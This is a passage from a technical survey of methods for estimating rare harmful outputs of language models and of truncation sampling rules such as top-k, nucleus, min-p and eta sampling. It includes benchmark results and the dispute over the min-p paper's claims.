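Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ after a paraphrase. Brute-force checks with 10,000 samples can't confirm a figure as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², and they used another language model to judge which answers were harmful. Still, a tail probability measured for one wording is evidently a poor guide to the probability for another.

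Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much lower probabilities on much smaller models. They fed random inputs to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Only the input is random, since the model always outputs its top token. For reliable comparison values, they ran over four billion inputs for each case and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find these rare outputs.

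Two of their methods use importance sampling. One shifts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients that measure how the token affects the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Their other two methods don't need to find any input that produces the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then computes the chance that the target scores highest. The more complex one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's internal state just before the output for each of n inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and recombines them in all n² ways, so 65,000 real states yield about four billion synthetic ones.

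Wu and Hilton report the average squared error in the logarithm of the probability. Taking the square root and converting back gives a typical error as a factor:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
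| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The best method for the largest model was typically off by a factor of about five, while always guessing the same number would have been off by a factor of 14. That accuracy is useful for an event with a probability of one in a hundred million, but it overstates how well the methods work, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this partly because many of the raw estimates were zero.

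Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice, so they retested the methods without the adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens as zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate them.

Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Their method starts with a population of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition but more scattered, and some were far too low. They conclude that the better choice depends on how harmful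 overestimates are compared with underestimates. For a safety bound, it is better for an estimate to be too high than too low.

In all of these tests, the rare event was a single token. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories would produce a 100-token passage that was very hard to read. Their method cuts a passage at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that favours hard-to-read passages. It then corrects for that bias.

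This method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. Dorman and colleagues caution that longer runs might substantially change the most extreme estimates, though they expect the order of magnitude to be right.

Dorman and colleagues also read the passages they found. Some of the hardest consisted of a nonsense name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave this text a high probability, though they note that no person would write it. Off-support mass can therefore collect around a simple pattern that the model has learned and extended too far, as well as spreading thinly and evenly over the vocabulary.

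*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for estimating how often random prompts lead to severe responses, which works even on commercial models accessible only through an interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were possible, but the paper does not claim that they are accurate for much rarer events. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses no samples and instead calculates how a distribution of inputs passes through the network. So far this works for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

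### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer who has tested a thousand queries may want to know what will happen over a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior. These probabilities are more informative than a record of which queries produced it, because a query that has never produced the behavior can still have a measurable chance of doing so.

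Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests how the largest of these probabilities should grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is. They then extend the line to rarer scores.

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁵. The tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by 5/6. If the trend continues, the worst in ten thousand will have an exponent of about −4.2, and the worst in a hundred thousand about −3.5, or a probability of roughly one in 3,000.

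Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

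However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the ones that missed were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer has no obvious way to tell beforehand which forecasts will miss.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They also acknowledge that the test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds.

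A single curve may not describe the whole tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) scored completions by how improbable their tokens were and examined the highest scores. Many of these completions were a different kind of text, such as code fragments or website boilerplate, and one extreme-value curve did not fit the mixture well. Catastrophic actions could pose the same problem. If a trader's small losses come from bad luck and market crashes come from very different behavior, the frequency of small losses is a poor basis for predicting crashes.

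### Only half of the ratio

All of these methods for rare events estimate the model's probability, P. The density ratio also requires D, but the methods don't transfer to people. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each outcome under the distribution of interest, which people can't supply as a model can, and no one can rerun a person four billion times.

The human rate can be estimated only from the historical record, and the 3/n rule applies there too. If a million comparable human decisions include no catastrophe, the 95 percent upper limit on D is three in a million. Even if a perfect estimator showed that the model causes the catastrophe once in a million decisions, the record would be consistent with people causing it three times as often as the model or a thousand times less often.

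The quantilizer's safety bound also holds relative to P, so its designer could do without D given a reliable estimate that catastrophes are rare enough under P. But every method here for making that estimate needs a definition of a catastrophe or a judge that recognises one, and the quantilizer was meant to work without either.

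## How do top-k, nucleus, min-p and related sampling rules cut the tail?

Truncation rules differ mainly in how far down the model's ranking of next tokens they cut. Nearly all of them keep every token above the cut, so they can't drop a bad token without also dropping every good one ranked below it.

### The common form

If A is the allowed set, meaning the tokens that a rule keeps at a given step, the sampler draws the next token from

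P_A(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

where the retained mass, Z, is the sum of P(x) over A. Dividing by Z makes every allowed token 1/Z times likelier than it was under the model. If Z is 0.95, that is an increase of about 5 percent. If Z is 0.05, each allowed token becomes 20 times likelier.

A strict rule may exclude every token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) defines the sampler so that it then takes the model's most probable token. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

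### The main rules

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the number of sensible next words varies with context, from one or two to hundreds. A small k makes the text bland where many words fit, while a large k lets in inappropriate words where few do, and rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one then makes those words likelier.

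Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, to let the number vary. It goes down the ranking and stops as soon as the tokens it has kept hold a share p of the probability:

A = the smallest set of top-ranked tokens for which Σ P(x) ≥ p

They cut the tail because they thought its tens of thousands of tokens were "over-represented in the aggregate". Garcés Arias and colleagues later found that people used tail tokens about as often as the models predicted, which doesn't support this as a general claim. But a tail with the right total probability can still be mostly junk, which is reason enough to cut it.

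Nucleus sampling works much like a quantilizer that uses the model's own probability as its utility function. It samples from the top fraction p of the probability mass and multiplies the probability of any next token by at most 1/p.

Nucleus sampling can exclude quite probable tokens because more probable ones have already filled its quota. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 allows no other next token. In general, it can drop a token with a probability of up to 1 − p, and even 0.01 is high for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

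Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, avoids this by testing each token against a fixed threshold:

A = {x : P(x) > ε}

Suggested probability thresholds include 0.0003 and 0.0009. Such a threshold works poorly when very many continuations are plausible. If 2,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.0005, a threshold of 0.0009 rejects them all, and the sampler falls back on a single token.

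Eta sampling, their preferred rule, lowers the threshold in such contexts:

A = {x : P(x) > η}, with η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−H))

Here H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, in natural-log units. With 2,000 equally likely tokens, exp(−H) is 0.0005, so the threshold falls to 0.03 × 0.0005 = 0.000015 and the rule keeps them all. However, junk tokens in the tail also raise H, which lowers the threshold and can cause the rule to keep them. For example, after the markup tag in Izzo's study, the model's distribution was far more spread out than the real one. With ε = 0.0009, the threshold would be 0.00064 using the real entropy but 0.00003 using the model's.

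Min-p sampling sets its threshold relative to the most probable token:

A = {x : P(x) ≥ b · P_max}

Min-p becomes stricter as the most likely token's probability rises. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed it for varied, creative text and recommend a base value b of 0.05 to 0.1. They acknowledge that contrastive decoding, an earlier method, included a similar threshold.

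*Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) objects that min-p considers only the top token's probability. Suppose that probability is 0.30 and b = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.03. If 20 other tokens have a probability of 0.035 each, min-p keeps them all. If 28 others have 0.025 each, min-p drops them all, and the sampler always picks the top token even though the model gives it a probability of only 0.30.

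*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) starts from the idea that each word in natural text should carry about as much information as one would expect in its context. The information in a token is −log P(x), and its expected value is the entropy H. The rule therefore ranks tokens by

|−log P(x) − H|

and keeps the lowest-scoring ones until they hold a share p of the probability. This can exclude the most probable token for being too predictable. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and p is 0.5, the rule keeps the two at 0.3 and drops the one at 0.4. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found that with p = 0.2, it dropped the top token in 8.8 percent of the steps they logged.

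### Two distributions worked through

Suppose we can sort tokens into sound ones, which people would sometimes use, and junk, which they never would. In a peaked distribution, four sound tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.015, and 50 junk tokens have 0.0001 each. In a flat distribution, 100 sound tokens have 0.0095 each, and 500 junk tokens have 0.0001 each.

| Rule | Peaked: sound kept, of 4 | Peaked: junk kept, of 50 | Peaked: Z | Flat: sound kept, of 100 | Flat: junk kept, of 500 | Flat: Z |
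|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 4 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 3 | 0 | 0.0285 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.97 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 100 | 200 | 0.97 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 0 | 0.995 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 0 | 0.995 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |

Top-k with k = 3 does little damage to the peaked distribution, but in the flat one it drops 97 sound tokens and makes the other three 35 times as likely. No single k suits both, because k = 100 would be ideal for the flat distribution but would let all the junk into the peaked one.

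In the peaked case, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 drops three sound tokens because the most likely token reaches the 0.9 threshold alone. In the flat case, it drops five of the 100 equally good tokens. Raising p to 0.97 in the flat case keeps all 100, but they hold only 0.95 of the probability, so the rule also admits 200 junk tokens to reach the threshold. About 2 percent of its draws are then junk.

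Min-p makes no errors on the flat distribution but drops three sound tokens from the peaked one. A base value of 0.015 would get both right, but 0.01 would let in all 500 junk tokens in the flat case.

Epsilon and eta sampling make no mistakes in this example, but the example favours them because it spreads the junk evenly, as the mixture model of Hewitt and colleagues assumes. If the junk in the peaked distribution were a single token with probability 0.005, both would keep it.

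### Temperature and the order of operations

Temperature also changes how much a sampler draws from the tail, but it removes nothing. It divides every token's score by a number T before softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P_T(x) = exp(z_x / T) / Σᵤ exp(z_u / T)

Sampling at temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the top tokens, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the tail. At T = 2, the top token in the peaked distribution falls from 0.90 to 0.48, while the junk's share of the total rises from 0.5 percent to 25 percent.

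For some rules, the allowed set depends on whether truncation comes before or after temperature scaling. If nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 runs first on the peaked distribution, it keeps only the top token, so temperature has no effect. If it runs after scaling with T = 2, it keeps all four sound tokens and 31 junk tokens, and 17 percent of draws are junk.

Min-p behaves more predictably because it compares each probability with the largest one. Running it after temperature T with base b keeps the same tokens as running it before with base bᵀ. At T = 2, a base of 0.1 therefore acts like a base of 0.01 without temperature. This keeps all four sound tokens and no junk in the peaked distribution, but in the flat one it admits all 500 junk tokens, which hold 34 percent of the probability after temperature is applied.

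Nguyen and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent and "sunlight" 1.3 percent. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4 percent and "sunlight" rises to 8.1 percent, with the rest spread over less suitable words. Min-p then keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and rescales their probabilities to 80.9 and 19.1 percent, while nucleus sampling also keeps "water" and "moisture".

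Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. For the other rules, the order varies between programs. Nguyen and colleagues describe min-p as running after temperature in Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp truncates first by default. The same settings can therefore produce different samplers in different programs.

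Applying temperature before or after truncation makes little difference at the temperatures most systems use. La Rosa found that reversing the order for nucleus and min-p changed accuracy on two benchmarks by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Some of that change must be noise, since the order has no effect at a temperature of exactly 1.

### Newer rules

Several rules from 2024 to 2026 were designed to make the cut less sensitive to temperature or to the top token alone. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses scores instead of probabilities and keeps each token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest. Dividing all the scores by the temperature T scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so the same tokens are kept at any temperature.

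Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced min-k, which has the same property, in *Min-k Sampling*. They object that the standard deviation in top-nσ mostly reflects irrelevant tokens, and instead look for a sharp drop in the ranked scores. Their rule cuts after the rank i with the largest value of (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁)/i. In the flat distribution, it correctly cuts after token 100. But dividing by i gives great weight to small gaps near the top. If one sound token were 5 percent more likely than each of the other 99, min-k would keep only that token.

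*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) proposes a rule with no parameter to tune. The rule keeps tokens whose probability is at least Σ P(x)², the chance that two independent draws from the model agree. This sum never exceeds the highest probability, so the allowed set is never empty. In the examples, the rule keeps only the top token of the peaked distribution and exactly the 100 sound tokens of the flat one. Because it computes its threshold after temperature scaling, the allowed set can still change with T.

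Top-H, from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, adds tokens from most to least probable for as long as the entropy of the rescaled set stays below a fixed fraction of the model's entropy, by default 0.4. Since entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of equal choices, this rule is very strict on flat distributions and would keep only seven of the 100 sound tokens.

### What the allowed set should contain

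Hewitt and colleagues offer a general answer: the allowed set should match the support of D, meaning all the tokens that people would ever use in that context. They call this desmoothing, since it aims to undo the smoothing that training adds. Their measure of failure has two parts:

loss = β₁ × D(dropped tokens) + β₂ × P_A(kept tokens that people never use)

The weights β₁ and β₂ express how bad it is to lose variety and to produce nonsense, respectively. If people use the 100 tokens in the flat example equally often, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 scores 0.05 for lost variety and zero for nonsense. With p = 0.97, it scores zero for lost variety and 0.02 for nonsense. A designer who mostly wants to avoid nonsense would choose p = 0.9.

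Nobody can compute this loss without knowing D, so Hewitt and colleagues derive two principles from their mixture model, which limits how probable an off-support token can be. Under the absolute principle, a rule should never drop a token whose probability is above a small fixed bound. Under the relative principle, it should drop a token only if its probability is also low compared with the rest of the distribution. Nucleus sampling violates the absolute principle when it drops a token with probability 0.04 because more probable tokens already add up to p. Epsilon sampling violates the relative principle when it rejects 2,000 equally good tokens because each falls below its cutoff.

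Eta sampling follows both. If the mixture model were true, a version of eta sampling that used the mixture's actual constants and the entropy of D would never keep an off-support token, and would drop no more than that guarantee requires.

The thresholds used in practice are much higher than this ideal. With the illustrative constants from earlier, no off-support token could have a probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. The usual ε of 0.0009 is about 200 times higher, so if the theory were right, eta sampling would often discard words that people do use. Hewitt and colleagues chose the threshold in their experiments by how closely the output resembled human text on the Mauve measure. If a higher threshold than the theory requires works better, that may be because real models concentrate their errors on certain tokens.

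Tang and colleagues also dispute that the smoothing is near-uniform. In the models they examined, most tokens' scores followed a bell curve. The exponentials of such scores follow a log-normal distribution, so some junk tokens are much more probable than others.

### When a threshold guarantees that people use a token

Finlayson and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the smoothing. It assumes only that the model never underestimates any token too badly. Suppose that for every token in a given context,

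log D(x) − log P(x) ≤ δ, or equivalently P(x) ≥ e^(−δ) D(x)

Then the model can't overestimate any token by more than 1 − e^(−δ):

P(x) − D(x) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

The proof uses only that both distributions sum to one, so any extra probability on token x has to come from the other tokens. Each of them can lose at most a share 1 − e^(−δ) of its true probability, and their true probabilities add up to at most one. So x can gain at most 1 − e^(−δ).

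If people never use x, then D(x) is zero and P(x) is at most 1 − e^(−δ). A rule that keeps only tokens whose probability is above this value therefore keeps only tokens that people sometimes use. For example, if the model gives every token at least 99 percent of its true probability, a threshold of 0.01 is safe.

This condition is demanding, because the guarantee holds at a threshold of 0.0009 only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 0.09 percent. The required threshold rises to 0.5 if the model gives even one token half its true probability, and to 0.99 if it gives one a hundredth. These thresholds are high because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the missing probability goes to a single junk token. Real errors are probably more spread out, so lower thresholds may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

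The guarantee is also weaker than a quantilizer needs. It shows only that D(x) is above zero, and a token that people use one time in a billion meets that test. If the model gives this token a probability of 0.02, it passes a threshold of 0.01 even though its density ratio is 20 million. Finlayson and colleagues note that a model can overestimate a token's log-probability by any amount, which is why they work with underestimates.

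### Using the softmax bottleneck

A threshold can't help when the model ranks a bad token above a good one. Finlayson and colleagues try to correct such mistakes where they come from the softmax bottleneck. If W is the matrix of the output layer's weights, with one row for each token, and the hidden state minimises log loss for its context, then

Wᵀ P = Wᵀ D

The tokens' weights have the same average under the model as under the human distribution. This rules out many possibilities for D but doesn't determine it.

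Their method, basis-aware threshold sampling, tests a token by searching for a distribution that satisfies this equation, gives the token zero probability, and gives no token more than e^δ times its probability under the model. If no such distribution exists, people must sometimes use the token, and the sampler accepts it. Otherwise it rejects the token and draws again.

The earlier cyclist example shows how this differs from a threshold. The model gave left, straight on and right a probability of one third each, so no threshold can separate the route into the tree from the two safe ones. The weights for the three routes are 1, 0 and −1, so the equation requires left and right to be equally likely under D, as they are under P. Suppose we also know that no route is more than twice as likely under D as under P.

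- Could the true probability of riding straight on be zero? Yes, if half the cyclists go left and half go right. The sampler rejects this route.
- Could the true probability of going left be zero? Then going right would have to be zero too, and everyone would ride straight on. That is three times the model's probability, which exceeds the limit of two, so the sampler accepts left. By symmetry, it accepts right.

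The sampler never generates a collision with the tree, though 1 percent of real cyclists hit it. Like a threshold, the method is meant to keep only what people do, but it isn't guaranteed to keep all of it.

On GPT-2, the method can reorder real words in the same way. After "Taylor", it accepts "Hanson" (probability 0.0017) but rejects the fragment "Sw" (0.0022). Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" scores highly because its weights resemble those of "Swift". But the method also rejects "Lee" and "Martin", which are good names.

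Solving the full search problem took over a minute for a single token. Finlayson and colleagues reduced this to about 0.1 seconds per token on average by keeping only about 20 constraints and skipping the search for tokens that were probable enough to pass anyway. The assumption that the hidden state minimises the loss in every context is harder to fix, because the network has to produce that state for contexts it has never seen. Izzo also found that the bottleneck could not explain most of the spread in the Pythia models, which further limits how much this correction can achieve.

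### Most rules keep nested sets

Ten of the twelve truncation rules that Khanbayov and Kurban list keep the K most probable tokens and differ only in how they choose K. Any two of these rules, applied to the same distribution, therefore keep nested sets, meaning that one set contains the other. The two exceptions are locally typical sampling and Top-W, which also takes into account how similar tokens are in the model's internal representation. Khanbayov and Kurban checked almost a billion logged cutoffs from the rules they had implemented and found no pair that wasn't nested.

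Nesting gives an exact formula for how much two rules differ at one step. If rule A allows fewer tokens than rule B, and their retained masses are Z_A and Z_B, the total variation distance between them is

TV(P_A, P_B) = 1 − Z_A / Z_B

This is because both rules keep the model's proportions among the tokens in A. Sampling with rule A is therefore the same as sampling with rule B, given that B picks a token in A. Rule B picks a token outside A with probability 1 − Z_A/Z_B, and rule A never does.

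In the flat example, the distance between nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and at p = 0.97 is 1 − 0.9025/0.97 = 0.07, while the distance between top-k and min-p is 0.97. With no truncation, Z_B is 1, so the distance between a truncated sampler and the model itself is 1 − Z. The formula requires both rules to use the same temperature.

One rule can be stricter than another at one step and looser at the next. Top-k with k = 3 allows more tokens than min-p in the peaked example and far fewer in the flat one.

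Small differences between samplers at each step soon lead to different texts. Khanbayov and Kurban ran pairs of samplers that share every token until one draws a token the other excludes. With min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 73 percent of the pairs had diverged within 256 tokens and 94 percent within 1,024. Quality differed far less, with the two samplers nearly equally accurate on mathematics problems.

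All prefix rules use the model's ranking, so switching from one to another can't correct a mistake in that ranking. A rule that allows "Hanson" after "Taylor" must also allow "Sw", which the model ranks higher. If the first word of a harmful plan ranks above the first word of a harmless one, no prefix rule can allow the harmless plan and exclude the harmful one at that step.

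## What does cutting the tail gain, and what does it lose?

Truncation greatly improved text from older language models, and it still keeps text usable when models are sampled at high temperature. Tests on newer models show little benefit at the temperatures most people use. Truncation also prevents models from generating some of the words that people choose.

### The tests that made truncation standard

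Holtzman and colleagues tested nucleus sampling on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages held out of its training data and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. The other methods included pure sampling, which draws from the full learned distribution, and beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once, looking for the most probable one.

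| Method | Perplexity | Overlap between texts | Stuck in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.31 | 0.3% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 0.44 | 28.9% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.28 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.32 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

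Perplexity here measures how unlikely each text is under the model. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap, so a lower score means they differ more from one another. A higher HUSE score means that generated text is harder to tell from human text. For HUSE, 20 people rated each of 200 texts per method.

The methods that look for the most probable text often got stuck repeating a phrase, because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats. Pure sampling instead drew too many unlikely tokens and then had to continue from the odd contexts they created. Asked to continue a story about unicorns that speak English, the model wrote about cattle that speak a "huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

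Nucleus sampling came close to human text on every measure, but so did top-k with k = 640. Top-k therefore scored poorly at k = 40 more because that setting is strict than because the method itself is flawed.

HUSE uses the probability that the sampler gives to each text, and a truncated sampler gives many human texts a probability of zero. Top-k and nucleus sampling therefore scored almost zero at first, even though people liked their output. Holtzman and colleagues then mixed the full distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. The nucleus sampling score of 0.97 is for this mixture, which at p = 0.95 draws up to 0.5 percent of its tokens from outside the nucleus.

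Hewitt and colleagues compared truncation rules on GPT-2 models of four sizes, tuning each rule to maximize Mauve, an automatic measure of similarity to human text. On the 355-million-parameter model, nucleus sampling scored 0.92 and pure sampling 0.37. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.94 and 0.88, so truncation raised the score much less. On every model, the four tuned rules (nucleus, locally typical, epsilon and eta) scored within 0.014 of each other.

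They also asked people to judge long documents. Each judge saw the first 35 tokens of a document and two possible 70-token endings, taken from documents at least 900 tokens long, and chose the more likely ending. With 100 judgments per comparison, people preferred human endings to nucleus sampling by 56 to 43 and to eta-sampling by 53 to 42. They preferred eta to nucleus by 53 to 39. Margins this small could be due to chance, but a larger study of eta and nucleus found a similar preference for eta, 159 to 118 with 17 ties, which was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

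Eta-sampling also escaped loops more often than nucleus sampling. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. With GPT-2 large, nucleus sampling kept repeating in 47 percent of continuations, compared with 26 percent for eta and 23 percent for epsilon. Once a loop has made its next token very likely, nucleus sampling may exclude every other token.

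### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p in an oral session at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They argued that it improves quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. For their main accuracy tests, they ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Temperature | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p |
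|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

Min-p clearly holds up better as the temperature rises. But both rules do best on both tests at the lowest temperature, where their scores are nearly equal. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. At a temperature of 3, min-p keeps the model coherent enough to answer, but the answers are no more accurate than guesses.

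The pattern was similar for Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters. At a temperature of 3, min-p scored 22.8 percent on GPQA and nucleus sampling scored 2.0 percent. The best score at any temperature was 40.2 percent, from nucleus sampling at 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. Of 70 participants, 54 passed the attention checks. For each setting, they read three stories and rated their quality and how much they differed. These are the averages for the settings meant to give high diversity, with p = 0.9 for nucleus sampling and b = 0.05 for min-p:

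| Temperature | Plain sampling: quality, diversity | Nucleus: quality, diversity | Min-p: quality, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96, 7.66 | 7.67, 7.04 | 8.02, 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85, 7.57 | 7.75, 7.66 | 7.98, 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83, 7.43 | 7.11, 7.49 | 7.57, 7.66 |

### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data behind these claims. The reviewed version of the min-p paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of all the ratings collected. It also pooled every setting into a single test of whether min-p beat nucleus sampling on average. These included a "low diversity" setting in which nucleus sampling used p = 0.1. That is close to greedy decoding, and the stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

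Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the high-diversity ratings, comparing min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 at the usual 5 percent level. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely, so they then applied a standard correction that divides the 5 percent by 12. After the correction, the only significant result was that min-p had higher quality than plain sampling at a temperature of 3. They also read the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p.

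These tests undermine the claim that min-p was consistently better, but they don't show that the samplers are equally good. Min-p has the highest average in every row of the ratings table, on both measures. Both analyses have a more serious weakness, which is that everyone rated the same three stories for a given setting. The ratings therefore measure those stories fairly precisely but are a poor guide to what the sampler usually produces.

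Another concern in the reanalysis was how each sampler had been tuned. In a test where a language model judged creative writing, the min-p team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling and ten times as many as for plain sampling. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score by chance alone. If chance moves each score by about one point, the best of ten equally good settings will score on average 1.5 points higher than a single setting.

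To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues tested 18 models on GSM8K with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. They then drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler and compared the samplers' best scores. This and a second run took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling was better for the other three. The min-p team objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the team's own notebook. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

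### How the min-p authors responded

Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper to include the missing ratings. They withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, a number that came from searching GitHub for "min-p". The original paper also reported the higher of two writing scores for min-p but the lower of two for nucleus sampling. The revised paper gives the higher nucleus score, and min-p leads by 52.0 to 50.4 at a temperature of 1.

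They also ran a second human study with new settings, one complete story in place of three short passages, and temperature applied before truncation instead of after. They say it "reinforced our findings". But Schaeffer and colleagues found in the same data that min-p beat the other samplers only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere, so a user who wanted the best stories would choose a different condition.

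Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare samplers at the same temperature. Nguyen and colleagues do, and defend this as "common practice" because users often pick a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues let each sampler use its best temperature. Min-p wins many same-temperature comparisons because it still works well at high temperatures, but that is useful only if high temperatures have a benefit that lower ones don't.

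Cutting the tail may allow more diversity at the same quality. In the original ratings, min-p at a temperature of 2 matched the quality of plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and scored 0.3 points higher on diversity. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so this is weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried 20 settings each for min-p and nucleus sampling on GSM8K, using a single 7-billion-parameter model, and found that min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety among correct answers. The large GSM8K sweep doesn't contradict this result, because it measured only accuracy.

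### When truncation improves accuracy

La Rosa tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, including two released in 2026, on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. With plain sampling, six lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10.

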